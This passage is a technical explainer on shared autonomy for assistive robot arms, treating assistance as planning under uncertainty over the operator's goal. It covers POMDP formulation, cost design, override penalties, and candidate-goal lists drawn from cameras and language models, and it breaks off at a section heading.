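# Shared autonomy as planning under uncertainty over the user's goal

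## Helping an operator before the robot knows the goal

In shared autonomy, a person and an automatic system jointly control one robot or one task. A typical example is a wheelchair-mounted arm that lets someone with little use of their hands pick up a glass or open a cupboard without calling a caregiver. The person steers with a joystick, and software adds its own movements to make steering easier. But the software doesn't know the person's goal. It can only infer the goal from the joystick movements, which come in while the arm is already moving.

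Engineers usually have the robot guess the operator's goal and help the operator reach it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) instead treats the goal as the unknown part of a planning problem. The robot looks for the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals the operator might have.

### Seven movements on two axes

Suppose an operator steers a six-axis robot arm with a joystick that only tilts forward and back and left and right. The arm can move its gripper in three directions, turn it about three axes, and open and close its fingers, for a total of seven movements. The joystick cannot control all seven at once, so the manufacturer divides them into small groups called control modes, and the operator presses a button to switch between them. Pushing the stick forward moves the gripper forward in one mode, while in others it raises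 or tilts the gripper or opens the fingers.

A two-axis joystick needs at least four modes to cover seven movements. The joystick supplied with Kinova's JACO, a wheelchair-mounted arm, also twists, so three modes are enough: one for moving the hand, one for turning the wrist and one for the fingers. Many users have no hand free for a joystick and steer by tongue, head, gaze or breath, using devices with just as few axes. *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of putting a book on a shelf. The operator moves and turns the gripper until it lines up with the book, closes the fingers, moves and turns again to line the book up with the shelf, and lets go, changing modes throughout.

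*Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2016) reports interviews with three people who used a JACO arm at home every day. All three had trouble changing modes. Simple tasks such as eating took so many movements that they often gave up and relied on their caregivers, and they had to concentrate hard to remember which mode the arm was in. In a timed experiment, six able-bodied people used a Kinova arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew the lid of a coffee jar. On average, they spent 17.4% of the time changing modes while the arm stood still. They did not get significantly faster at switching over half an hour, during which they averaged more than a hundred switches each. Six people is a small sample and half an hour is little practice, but one of the home users had more than three years' experience and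 still found the arm hard work because of mode switching.

Switching modes also changes where people steer. In a simulation by Herlant and colleagues, participants moved a point around obstacles on a screen, vertically in one mode and horizontally in the other. With no delay on switching, nearly everyone given a choice of two routes took the shorter one, through a tunnel. When each switch added a one-second delay, some of them took the longer route because it needed fewer switches. An operator's path therefore depends on the interface as well as the destination, which makes the destination harder to infer from the path.

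*Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that mode switching was still the standard way to control wheelchair-mounted arms in late 2025. In its study, 11 participants without disabilities averaged 11.1 mode switches and 52.7 pauses per trial across three kitchen tasks when using the conventional modes.

A better interface can reduce some of this tedium without guessing the operator's goal. Wang and colleagues rearranged the modes so that the operator points the gripper and then drives it in that direction, and the average time fell from 111.9 to 76.8 seconds. Tao and colleagues had a large language model choose what each joystick direction should do next, based on a description of the scene. Wang and colleagues also object that goal-based assistance needs the set of possible goals, which is difficult to obtain in practice. The objection is fair, and choosing that set is a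 real part of the work. But even with a better mapping, the operator must still control the whole movement, and able-bodied people using a three-axis joystick still made 7.4 mode switches per trial with the rearranged modes.

### When the goal becomes clear

To take over more of the work, the software needs to know where the arm should end up, because the wrist angle that suits the handle of a mug is wrong for a plate. The operator could choose an object from a menu and let the arm do the rest. Herlant and colleagues note that such systems are easy to operate, but that taking control away often leaves people less satisfied. The arm can also reach only the objects on the menu. Alternatively, the operator can keep steering while the software infers the goal from the steering.

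The operator's steering may not reveal the goal until late in the approach. Suppose two cups stand 10 cm apart, and the gripper starts 60 cm in front of the point midway between them. The directions to the two cups differ by less than 10 degrees, so with a coarse joystick a push meant for one cup looks much like a push meant for the other. When the gripper is 10 cm from the midpoint, the difference has grown to 53 degrees and a push to the left is hard to mistake. By then the operator has steered five-sixths of the way without help. More objects make the goal harder to infer, and Javdani and colleagues observed in 2015 that it is sometimes impossible to predict a single goal in a cluttered scene.

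The operator can also be unsure which goal the robot has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes someone reaching for a tissue with a cup nearby in much the same direction. The software has already identified the tissue as the goal with high confidence, and it moves the arm efficiently toward it. But the same motion could lead to the cup, so the operator cannot tell whether it is safe to let go of the stick, and keeps steering.

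Predict-then-blend systems pick the most likely goal and compute the motion a fully automatic arm would make toward it. They then mix this motion into the operator's input, giving it more weight when confidence in the prediction is higher. With the two cups, such a system either adds little help for most of the approach or commits early and risks pulling the arm toward the wrong cup.

For most of the approach, it hardly matters which cup the operator wants. If the arm drives straight ahead for 40 cm and only then turns toward the right cup, the whole path is about 4 mm longer than a straight line. Planning over all the goals at once makes use of this, because the robot can take actions that help toward several goals without knowing which one is the true goal. Javdani and colleagues illustrate the idea with two positions of a robot hand. When both goals are ahead of the hand, moving forward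 makes progress toward each, even if they are equally probable. When the hand is directly between the goals, no action helps with both, so the assistance grows only as one goal becomes more probable, much as it does under blending. The advantage therefore depends on where the objects are relative to the arm, and in some scenes there is none.

This assistance also eases the mode problem, because the software can command all of the arm's axes at once, whatever mode the joystick is in. In one grasping trial from Javdani and colleagues, the operator pushes forward and then left, and the system assigns higher probability to the objects in that direction. Once one object is much more likely than the others, the system rotates the gripper to suit it, which the operator would otherwise have to do in a separate mode.

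### The vocabulary of planning

A *state* describes whatever affects what happens next. For the arm, this is mainly the gripper's position and angle. An *action* is what the robot does in one step, such as moving the gripper forward at 10 cm per second for a tenth of a second. A *cost* is a number that the designer assigns to each step so that the planner can compare courses of action. For example, each second that passes before the cup is in the gripper might add one point. *Cost-to-go* is the total cost expected from a state onward. At 10 cm per second, a gripper 60 cm from the cup has a cost-to-go of 6.

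A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, combines states, actions and costs with a rule for how each action changes the state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, the gripper's next position depends on where it is now and what command it receives, not on how it got there. Solving an MDP means finding the best action for every state. If the software knew which cup the operator wanted, solving an MDP would be enough. At each position, the arm would take the action that minimizes the cost of the step plus the cost-to-go afterwards.

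The robot does not know which cup the operator wants, so the state has a *hidden* part, which the planner cannot observe directly. Sensors can measure the arm's joints but not the operator's choice of cup. The planner therefore keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible goal. With two cups, the belief might start at 0.5 for each, then move to 0.7 for the left cup and 0.3 for the right after the operator pushes left.

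A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. The planner chooses actions according to its belief about the hidden part and revises that belief as observations arrive. In shared autonomy, the observations are the operator's inputs. Someone who wants the left cup is more likely to push left, so a push to the left raises that cup's probability. The planner averages costs over the possible goals, weighting each goal by its probability. If the gripper is two seconds from the left cup and four from the right, and the belief gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected cost-to-go is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6 seconds, provided that the arm will learn the true goal before it has to choose between the cups.

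An exact solution also accounts for what later observations will reveal, so it may include actions taken only to learn about the goal. It has to specify an action for each of infinitely many possible beliefs. Javdani and colleagues called the exact problem intractable and used an approximation that plans as if the goal will become known after the next step.

### Where the approach came from

Karl Johan Åström described the general framework of decision processes with incomplete information in 1965, long before it was used on robot arms. Work on assisted steering developed separately. Some systems took over once they had predicted the goal with high confidence, and others guided the arm along preset paths.

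In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) described many of these methods as forms of policy blending, in which the robot predicts the operator's intent and then arbitrates between the operator's input and its own. The user study in the journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), indicated that arbitration should depend on context, including the robot's confidence and the particular user.

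Planning for more than one goal has its own history. In *Recognition, Prediction, and Planning for Assisted Teleoperation of Freeform Tasks*, Hauser (2012) let people steer a six-dimensional arm with a two-dimensional mouse while a planner continually updated the trajectory to match its estimates of the task. A journal version followed in 2013. As Javdani and colleagues describe it, Hauser's planner minimised expected cost over the entire distribution of goals, assuming no further information would arrive, and replanned whenever the distribution changed. To keep the computation fast, it used squared distance as the cost.

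The POMDP formulation of 2015 removed that restriction on the cost and accounted for the operator's future inputs. Its forerunners outside robotics include Fern and Tadepalli's models of an assistant that suggests actions for a user to accept or reject. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Collaboration* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2018; preprint 2017) extended the method to teaming, where person and robot act separately toward related goals.

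Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) still call blending the standard approach in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, and Liu and colleagues likewise describe standard systems as helping toward the single most likely goal. Blending probably remains standard partly because it is simple, and perhaps also because users like the control it leaves them. Participants in the 2015 study worked faster with the POMDP method but tended to prefer blending for that reason.

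### What a builder has to decide

Early choices in designing a POMDP-based assistant limit what later choices can achieve.

1. What goes into the planning problem, and above all what the arm incurs a cost for. If only time counts, the arm has no reason to respect the operator's input.
2. Which goals to consider. The software reasons only about the goals on its list, so, as Fu and colleagues stress, the true one has to be there.
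3. How people steer toward a goal, including how badly. Without some model of this, an input is no evidence of anything.
4. How to revise the belief as inputs arrive, without mistaking the robot's own assistance for the operator's intent.
5. Which action to take when the belief is still spread over several goals.
6. Whether a cheap approximation is good enough or a more exact planner justifies the extra computing.
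7. Whether the arm should ever move in order to learn the goal, given that the operator may find this irritating.
8. How to test the result against predict-then-blend, and what to measure, since speed and satisfaction can point in opposite directions.
9. How to notice that the belief has settled on the wrong goal, and how to let the operator put it right.

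## Writing assistance down as a planning problem

The builder first decides what to include in the planning problem. A grid version of the two-cup scene has every component of a POMDP and is small enough to work out by hand.

### Two cups on a grid

The gripper starts at (0, 0), where the first coordinate counts cells to the right and the second counts cells forward. The left cup is at (−2, 4) and the right cup is at (2, 4). At each turn, the operator pushes the joystick left, right or forward. The robot sees the push, then moves the gripper one cell in any of those three directions, whether or not it matches the push. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the robot initially assigns each cup a probability of 0.5 of being the operator's goal.

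The cost-to-go is the number of cells the gripper still has to cross. The left and right cups are each 2 cells to the side and 4 cells ahead, so each is 2 + 4 = 6 steps away. A step forward leaves 5 steps to either cup, while a step left leaves 5 to the left cup and 7 to the right one.

### The pieces of the POMDP

The state is a pair, *s* = (*x*, *g*), where *x* is the gripper's visible position and *g* is the operator's hidden goal. The table lists the other symbols and what each one stands for on the grid.

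| Piece | Symbol | On a robot arm | On the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible state | *x* | Position and angle of the gripper | The gripper's cell |
| Hidden goal | *g* | The object the operator wants | Left cup or right cup |
| Input | *u* | Joystick command | Push left, right or forward |
| Robot action | *a* | Velocity command | Step left, right or forward |
| Transition | *T* | How commands move the arm | The gripper moves one cell; the goal stays the same |
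| Cost | *C*(*s*, *u*, *a*) | A number the designer chooses | 1 per step |
| Belief | *b*(*g*) | A probability for each object | 0.5 and 0.5 at the start |

The transition rule changes *x* and leaves *g* unchanged, so nothing the robot does can change which cup the operator wants. If the operator wants the left cup, a forward step takes the state from ((0, 0), left) to ((0, 1), left).

The robot needs a model of the operator to revise its belief after a push. This model, *p*(*u* | *x*, *g*), gives the probability that someone at *x* who wants *g* will give input *u*.

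Designers can also add actions that do not move the arm. *Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input* (2025) includes a "hold action" that pauses the robot until the operator's inputs make the goal clear enough.

The planner looks for a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every combination of position, belief and input. The best policy has the lowest expected total cost:

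E[*C*(*s*₀, *u*₀, *a*₀) + *C*(*s*₁, *u*₁, *a*₁) + *C*(*s*₂, *u*₂, *a*₂) + …]

The expectation covers the inputs that the operator might give along the way as well as the possible goals.

Because the robot can see *x*, its belief needs only one probability per goal, however complicated the arm is. The goal also stays constant. *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues, 2016) studies problems of this class and shows that such a problem is equivalent to a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each value of the hidden part. On the grid there are two MDPs, one for an operator who wants the left cup and one for an operator who wants the right. Each is easy to solve by itself, but the robot has to act without knowing which of them it is in.

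### Charging the robot for overriding the operator

In a textbook POMDP, the cost depends only on the state and the action, and an observation matters only as evidence about the hidden part of the state. Javdani and colleagues let the cost depend on the observed input as well, and described this as "non-standard". They did so because a joystick push is also a command. If the cost did not depend on the input, a push would affect the robot's movement only through the robot's belief, so two opposite pushes that produced the same belief would lead to the same movement.

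Suppose the robot is certain the operator wants the left cup, and the operator pushes right from the starting cell. Reaching the cup takes 8 steps if the robot carries out the push and 6 if it steps left instead. If the only cost is 1 per step, the robot overrides the push. If there is also a penalty *λ* each time the robot's step differs from the input, and the operator's later pushes agree with the robot's steps, overriding costs 6 + *λ*. The robot then overrides only if *λ* is less than 2. The basic grid example sets *λ* to zero.

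The 2015 system used a continuous version of this penalty. It added (*a* − *D*(*u*))² to the cost of the movement, where *D*(*u*) is the velocity the arm would have if the operator were steering it directly. The formulation is still valid because the planner can treat the current input as an extra visible part of the state.

To support the penalty, Javdani and colleagues cited evidence that users like to keep control. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), Kim, Knudsen and colleagues trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to use a wheelchair-mounted arm over three weeks, either manually or in an autonomous mode. By the end, completion times were similar and the autonomous mode took significantly less effort, but satisfaction did not rise to match. The study did not test small corrections to a person's steering, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

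Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested intermediate amounts of help. Their 24 participants steered an arm toward an object while the robot contributed between 0 and 100% of the command. As the robot's share rose, participants felt less that they were causing the movement, even though the gripper took shorter paths. The software was given the correct object as its only goal, so wrong guesses cannot explain the result. Participants' ratings of agency also tended to be low when the angle between the joystick command and the arm's motion was large. This supports penalizing the robot for deviating from the user's command. However, Collier and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to people with disabilities, who may experience agency differently.

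Software can also limit overriding instead of penalizing it. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes software that learns a value for each action and rescales the values so the worst action scores 0 and the best scores 1. It discards every action that scores below 1 minus a tolerance, then executes the remaining action closest to the operator's input. At a tolerance of 0 the robot always takes the best action, and at 1 it follows the operator. On the grid, the push to the right is the worst of the three steps, so it scores 0 and the robot rejects it at any tolerance below 1, no matter how few steps it would waste.

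The right tolerance depends on the operator. In a moon-landing game, a tolerance of about 0.5 worked best for simulated pilots who reacted late or sometimes pressed the wrong key. For a pilot who only signalled the direction of the landing site and did not use the main engine, the best tolerance was 0. The right penalty probably depends on the operator too, since someone who steers badly gains more from being overridden than someone who steers well.

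### Whether the input moves the arm

In the 2015 formulation, only the robot's action moves the arm. The operator's command affects the motion by influencing which action the robot chooses, and the penalty keeps that action close to the command. The grid example works this way. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, instead let both the operator's command and the robot's action move the arm. The command takes effect as it would under direct control, the robot adds its own velocity, and the cost no longer includes the penalty.

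The formulations produce the same motion if the planner linearises the problem, which means that it replaces the expected cost-to-go with a straight-line approximation. Let *G* be the slope of that line, or how fast the expected cost rises as the velocity changes, and let *u* stand for the velocity that the operator commands. The 2015 planner then minimises

*G* · *a* + (*a* − *u*)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives *G* + 2(*a* − *u*) = 0, so *a* = *u* − *G*/2. The arm carries out the operator's command plus a correction of −*G*/2, which points toward lower cost. In the 2017 version, the arm carries out *u* unchanged and the robot adds a movement in the same direction as the correction. If the planner scales that movement to −*G*/2, both versions produce the same motion. For example, if the operator commands 8 cm per second to the left and the correction is 3 cm per second forward, the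 gripper moves left at 8 cm per second and forward at 3 in either version.

A straight line is usually a good approximation over one step. Javdani and colleagues' system updates 50 times a second, so a gripper travelling at 10 cm per second moves only 2 mm between updates. The approximation is worse where the slope changes abruptly, such as where the nearest grasp pose switches from one side of a mug to the other.

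The derivation also shows that the penalty does little to stop the robot from opposing the operator. If the operator pushes left at 3 cm per second and the correction is 3 cm per second to the right, the gripper stands still. Doubling the penalty's weight only halves the correction. The penalty is also the same for turning the wrist, which the joystick may be unable to command in its current mode, as for an equally large movement against the stick. A designer who mainly wants to stop the robot from opposing the operator would need a penalty that treats these two movements differently.

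### Choosing what a step costs

The simplest cost is time, as on the grid. The Javdani studies used a cost based on distance that behaves like time for most of the approach. If *d* is the gripper's distance from the target after a step, the cost of the step is

- *α* when *d* is greater than *δ*,
- (*α*/*δ*) × *d* when *d* is *δ* or less.

The designer chooses both constants. With *α* = 1 and *δ* = 10 cm, a step has a cost of 1 if it ends 30 cm from the target, 0.5 if it ends 5 cm away, and 0 if it ends on the target. Javdani and colleagues chose this shape because they had seen users move quickly and steadily when far from an object, then slow down to line up the gripper.

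The robot's help depends on how steeply the cost-to-go falls as the gripper nears the target. Suppose the gripper travels straight to the target at a constant speed. Farther than *δ* from the target, each centimetre of progress saves the same amount of time at the full rate *α*, so the slope is constant and the help is steady. Within *δ*, each centimetre reduces the cost-to-go by less than the one before. At 5 cm the slope is half its value beyond *δ*, and at 1 cm it is a tenth. The assistance therefore fades as the gripper arrives, which lets the operator adjust the final position. When the gripper is far from several possible goals, the robot moves toward all of them in proportion to their probabilities.

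With this cost function, the planner can calculate the cost-to-go from a formula instead of searching for it, which makes 50 updates a second possible. But the function includes no penalty for collisions, and Javdani and colleagues presented it as a baseline that a better one could improve on.

The same function also models the operator's steering, so a mistake in the cost affects both how the robot interprets inputs and how it helps. Recordings from the grasping study suggest this was a problem for some people. One participant who preferred blending often pushed against the assistance. When Javdani and colleagues recalculated the assistance as if the robot had known the true goal, it still opposed some of that participant's inputs. The robot seems to have been following a path the participant did not want, although the participant finished faster with this assistance than with blending.

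Effort is another candidate. The operator model of Liu and colleagues rewards an input for bringing the gripper closer to the goal and penalizes it for its size. They do not penalize the robot for the size of its movements, because robots do not get tired.

For an arm with control modes, the cost could include mode switches. Herlant and colleagues measured how long people took to press a key and to change modes in their on-screen navigation task. They used these times as costs and calculated the fastest route to the goal from every position. Participants were in the time-optimal mode between 73% and 93% of the time, depending on the map, so time seems a fair first approximation to what people minimise. On the real arm, however, the average switch took from about 1 to 3.2 seconds, depending on the modes involved. The cost of a switch would therefore have to vary with the modes, and *x* would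 have to record the current mode.

After a later study in which people used a robot arm to spear food, Javdani and colleagues suggested separate penalties for rotation and mode switches, because they believed participants found orienting the fork much more tedious than moving it. These penalties are hard to add because they depend on what the operator will do later. Javdani and colleagues avoided predicting this in their experiments by calculating the cost-to-go as if the operator would let go of the joystick and the robot would finish alone. Under that simplification, the operator's future effort is always zero, so a penalty on it would have no effect.

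A designer who includes several costs also has to weigh them against each other. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) treats task success and human effort as separate objectives in systems that switch control between a person and a machine. It computes the policies for which neither objective can be improved without worsening the other. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the user still has to supply weights to select one of these policies.

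Changing the cost function can also change what counts as help. In a gift-wrapping task from the 2017 paper, a person tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped them, and the two could not work on the same box at once. The robot's cost depended on its distance from a box that the person was not using. The robot still inferred the person's goal, but when it assigned a high probability to the person reaching for one box, it moved toward another.

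### What the assumptions exclude

**The goal does not change.** This assumption excludes an operator who reaches for the left cup, sees that it is empty and turns to the right one. It allows a change of grasp if the goal is the object and each grasp pose is a separate target. Herlant and colleagues saw participants change their minds about where to grab an object in the middle of a movement.

**The operator ignores the assistance.** The operator model, *p*(*u* | *x*, *g*), contains no robot action. The modeled operator responds to where the arm is, including where the robot has moved it, but does not anticipate help. The model therefore excludes people who ease off because the robot is doing the work, as some participants in the 2015 study did. One of them never steered along one axis because the robot always moved toward all the objects along that axis. The system of Liu and colleagues relies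 on operators letting go once they see where the arm is heading, yet its belief update uses a model that omits the robot's motion. Javdani and colleagues noted that there are more general models of operators who adapt, but considered them intractable for continuous movement.

**The robot sees the input before it acts.** This assumption excludes a long delay between the joystick and the planner, as on a remote arm with a slow connection. If the robot acted first, it would have to average the cost over all the inputs the operator might give. Leaving the joystick alone also counts as an input. When the operator did this, the 2015 system kept moving toward the position with the lowest expected cost, whereas the arm in Collier and colleagues' study moved only while the participant was using the joystick.

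The formulation treats only the user's goal as uncertain. It takes the positions of the gripper and the objects as exact, so it doesn't account for camera errors. In the food-spearing study, some participants tried to correct small errors in the detected position of the food, but the assistance kept moving the fork back.

The planning formulation assumes that the robot knows how the arm moves, how people steer, and which goals are possible. Reddy and colleagues dropped all three assumptions by having the software learn from trial and error and from feedback on whether each attempt succeeded. Training took between 236 and 800 simulated landings, depending on the pilot. When a roughly correct model of the pilot was available, using it to infer the goal worked better than learning from the raw inputs.

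This formulation assumes that the operator's true goal is among the candidates. If the only candidates are two cups and the operator wants a bowl, the bowl has a probability of zero, and no input can raise it. The probabilities of the two cups still add up to 1, so the robot will keep helping the operator reach a cup.

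## Choosing the candidate goals

A goal missing from the list of candidates can never gain probability, so the list limits what the robot can infer later. A listed goal can recover from a low starting probability. For example, if a goal starts at 1% and the user makes five pushes that are each three times as likely under that goal as under the others, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, raises it to 71%.

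Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, tested what happens when the user's true goal is missing from the software's list. Eighteen people steered a Kinova arm toward an object that stood behind and between two others. In one condition, the software listed only the two front objects and blended the user's commands with motion toward whichever seemed more likely to be the goal. Participants did significantly better with no assistance. The arm kept switching between the front objects, and one participant complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Nobody preferred this version, and people could finish the task only because the robot's share of the command never exceeded 80%. Belsare and colleagues designed the task to mislead the software, so a missing goal may usually do less harm.

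Planning over all the listed goals at once does not avoid the problem, as Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*.

### Lists from a designer or a camera

In the simplest case, the designer lists the objects and their positions in advance. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, call this kind of system the gold standard for tasks the robot already knows. A fixed list suits objects that stay in place, such as light switches and oven doors, but it can still be useful after objects such as groceries have moved. In another of Belsare and colleagues' tasks, the listed positions were right at the start and became wrong as objects moved. Participants were still significantly faster than without assistance, and a list that a camera kept up to date was not significantly better.

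That camera sat on the robot's wrist. An object detector counted the objects in view, and a clustering algorithm divided the camera's 3D points into that many groups. The centre of each group became a goal. In a simple pick-and-place task, completion times were within 10.5% of those with a perfect list of goals. However, the method depends on an accurate count. If the detector counts two neighbouring cups as one object, the method puts a single goal in the gap between them. The designers also had to specify where objects could be placed.

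*GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on whether the gripper could grasp each candidate. It also discards anything within 1 to 3 cm of the supporting surface, because labels and bumps otherwise produce false candidates. The same filter could remove a spoon lying flat on the table. In recordings of 20 manipulation steps, the software always placed the operator's intent within the correct set of grasp candidates, and it took 3.7 seconds to reach a confident prediction. The conditions were favorable, since a single operator made the recordings for each experiment and held the arm still for 10 seconds before every step, and the arm gave no assistance. Each analysis of the scene takes almost 5 seconds, and the list of candidates then stays the same until the next analysis.

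A camera can find a sponge, but it can't show whether the operator reaching for it wants to wipe a plate with it or drop it in the sink. In *From Perception to Assistance*, by Da Silva and colleagues (2026), the operator names the target and vision software locates it. This removes most of the guessing, but Belsare and colleagues note that many disabled users cannot use a language interface.

### Continuous goals

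Words are also too imprecise to specify some goals. Javdani and colleagues give two examples in which the possibilities form a continuum: where to set an object down and how large a bite of food to cut.

A designer can divide a continuous range of goals into discrete candidates. A shelf of 60 by 40 cm has 96 candidate spots at 5 cm spacing and 2,400 at 1 cm. It is almost impossible to tell from the operator's steering which of two neighbouring spots is the goal. This matters little for a planner that minimises expected cost, since moving toward one spot also brings the arm closer to its neighbours. But a system that waits for one candidate to reach 80% probability may never help, because the probability stays spread over several adjacent spots.

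Other systems do not use a list of candidate goals. Losey and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, considered goal-based assistance unsuitable for a cooking task, partly because the operator also had to control how the arm moved, such as by keeping a container upright. They instead had the robot learn a mapping from joystick inputs to useful arm movements. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ASHA*, trained software to help people turn a valve to any angle on a full circle, and it succeeded 80% of the time with expert users. A valve angle is a single number, though, so it is a simpler goal than a place on a cluttered shelf, which has at least two coordinates and an orientation.

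### Goals as particles

Language models can propose goals during the task. Fu and colleagues use this ability in a *particle filter*, a standard method for tracking something hidden with a collection of weighted guesses, called particles. The filter raises the weight of guesses that fit new observations and regularly replaces the collection with new guesses.

In their system, the hidden quantity is the operator's current goal, and each particle is a candidate such as "open the oven". The weights are the belief, and the observations are joystick inputs. After an input *u*, the weight of goal *g* changes according to

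*w*ₜ₊₁(*g*) ∝ *p*(*u*ₜ | *x*ₜ, *g*) × *w*ₜ(*g*),

where ∝ means that the software then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is the same update as with a fixed list. The new part is a transition model *f*, which produces the next list *L* from the state, the present list and its weights:

*L*ₜ₊₁ ~ *f*(*x*ₜ, *L*ₜ, *w*ₜ).

A fixed list is the special case in which *f* runs only once, before the operator starts. It takes all conceivable goals and the designer's initial weights, and returns a short list. With the two cups on the grid, *f* would return the left and right cups, each with a weight of 0.5. In the general case, *f* runs again after the operator picks up a cup, and might return "put the cup in the sink" and "put the cup on the shelf". The filter therefore removes the need to assume that the goal never changes.

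Fu and colleagues use a large language model as *f*. Object detectors turn the camera images into a text description of what is where, and the model receives this along with the goals that the operator has already completed or rejected. Many parallel calls each propose a goal as an action and an object. The software merges proposals that mean the same thing and goes through them one by one until it estimates that it has covered enough of the possibilities. The estimate, named after Good and Turing, is

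coverage = 1 − (goals proposed exactly once) / (all proposals so far).

The software stops once coverage reaches 0.95 and drops the goals that came up only once. For example, the first of 20 proposals might be to push the microwave, and the other 19 to open the oven (9 times), pick up the sponge (6) and pick up the plate (4). Coverage is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The software drops the microwave goal, and the other three start with weights of 9/19, 6/19 and 4/19. Taken literally, the rule would also stop after two identical proposals, since no goal would have appeared only once. Anyone copying the rule can prevent this by setting a minimum number of proposals.

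The software weighs each input by comparing its direction with the motion the robot would make for each goal. No weight can exceed 0.95, so the filter never treats a goal as certain. If the input points more than 90 degrees away from the motion for every goal, the software selects no goal and gives the operator full control. The language model's next proposals take into account the failure to match a goal.

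The robot starts to help when one goal's weight passes 0.8, and its motion then makes up only 10% of the command. Fu and colleagues kept this share low so that the operator could always override the robot. The language model writes short programs that produce the motions for each goal, and revises them after seeing how the operator completed the task.

### Testing the particle filter

Fu and colleagues compared the particle filter with direct control, SAPS, and Casper in a study where 12 people used a joystick to complete tabletop tasks in three scenes. With SAPS, users say their goal aloud and a pretrained model turns it into arm movements. Casper also uses a foundation model to infer goals. In the first two scenes, the particle filter and Casper had a library of relevant skills, and SAPS had extra training on the tasks. In the third scene, none of these three systems had any preparation.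 A trial counted as a success if it took less than 90 seconds.

In the prepared scenes, the particle filter had a higher success rate and a lower total time than SAPS or Casper, and it predicted goals more accurately than Casper. In the unprepared scene, participants had to steer through the whole task the first time, because the robot had no skills for it. By the third attempt, all of them succeeded, compared with about 67% for SAPS. Participants repeated this scene only with the particle filter, so some of the improvement could come from their own practice.

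The particle filter was about as fast and as successful as direct control, but participants spent less of the time steering. Eleven of the 12 participants liked it best, and the other preferred direct control. Eight ranked SAPS last, and users said it "often resisted their inputs".

The study provides stronger evidence for the whole system than for the changing list. No condition used the same inference and skills with a fixed list, so how much the new proposals contributed is unknown. Fu and colleagues also attached markers to the objects to keep recognition errors out of the comparison, but in a home those errors would affect the list.

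### Committing to one goal

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system tested on a mobile robot with two arms. The system uses vision-language models, which take images as well as text. While the operator steers, one model looks at the scene and lists feasible combinations of a skill and an object, such as "pick up the apple". It leaves out placing when the gripper is empty. A second model chooses from this list using a series of recent images, in which the software has highlighted the gripper and drawn an arrow to show its motion.

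Casper queries the second model several times in parallel and suggests the action aloud only if enough answers agree. If the operator confirms with a key press, the robot carries out the whole skill by itself. Otherwise, the operator keeps steering. In recorded trials, accuracy improved with longer histories up to about 100 time steps and then levelled off. Without the agreement check, a larger share of the predictions were wrong at every history length.

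Thirteen able-bodied people used Casper for three multi-step tasks, such as choosing a jar of pasta, driving to a table and pouring the pasta into a container. The study compared Casper with direct control and two simpler forms of assistance, HAT and RBII. HAT chose the goal by its distance from the gripper, and RBII used Bayesian inference over the history of those distances.

| | Casper | Direct control | HAT | RBII |
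|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 88.9% | 76.4% | 40.3% | 45.0% |
| Completion time | 218.5 s | 256.0 s | 248.0 s | 253.1 s |

Participants also reported a lower workload with Casper on most measures, though some found it slow to respond. The two simpler systems could only infer which object to grasp, so Casper supplied the skill and these systems chose the object. Adding joystick inputs to RBII made little difference to its performance in recorded trials.

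Some of Casper's advantage may come from better priors. In one example, the simpler systems predicted that the operator wanted to pour pasta into a sweetener box, because the gripper had moved closer to the box than to the pan. Casper chose the pan. A Bayesian system that gave the sweetener box a low initial probability might have chosen the pan too.

Casper proposes one guess at a time. The confirmation step stops a wrong guess from moving the arm, but every wrong guess interrupts the operator. In Fu and colleagues' study, Casper often inferred the wrong task, which made trials longer, and users complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The particle filter keeps some weight on the second most likely goal, so a few more pushes can make that goal the most likely without the system asking the operator a question.

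The two studies give different impressions of Casper, perhaps because they used different robots, tasks and underlying models. Neither tested the effect of the number of goals the system keeps on its own. The better argument for keeping several goals is that a planner needs them to find actions that help with more than one. Fu and colleagues' system does not yet look for such actions, because it helps only with the top goal. A builder could pass the system's goal weights to an expected-cost planner, but would also need a cost-to-go for each proposed goal, which is easy to obtain for reaching a cup but harder for wiping a plate.

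In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) do without the candidate list. They trained a vision-language model to describe in its own words both the operator's current action ("pick up the apple") and its purpose ("put the apple on the plate"). The operator approves the description before the robot takes over. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in meaning, the model's descriptions of the purpose scored 0.821, against 0.554 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.470 for GPT-4o. General-purpose models evidently still need extra training to do this well. The trained model was also faster, taking about 0.7 seconds to respond, compared with 1.9 to 3.5 for the other two. But it produces a single description with no calibrated confidence estimate, so a planner has no probabilities over possible goals with which to average costs.

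### Setting up the list

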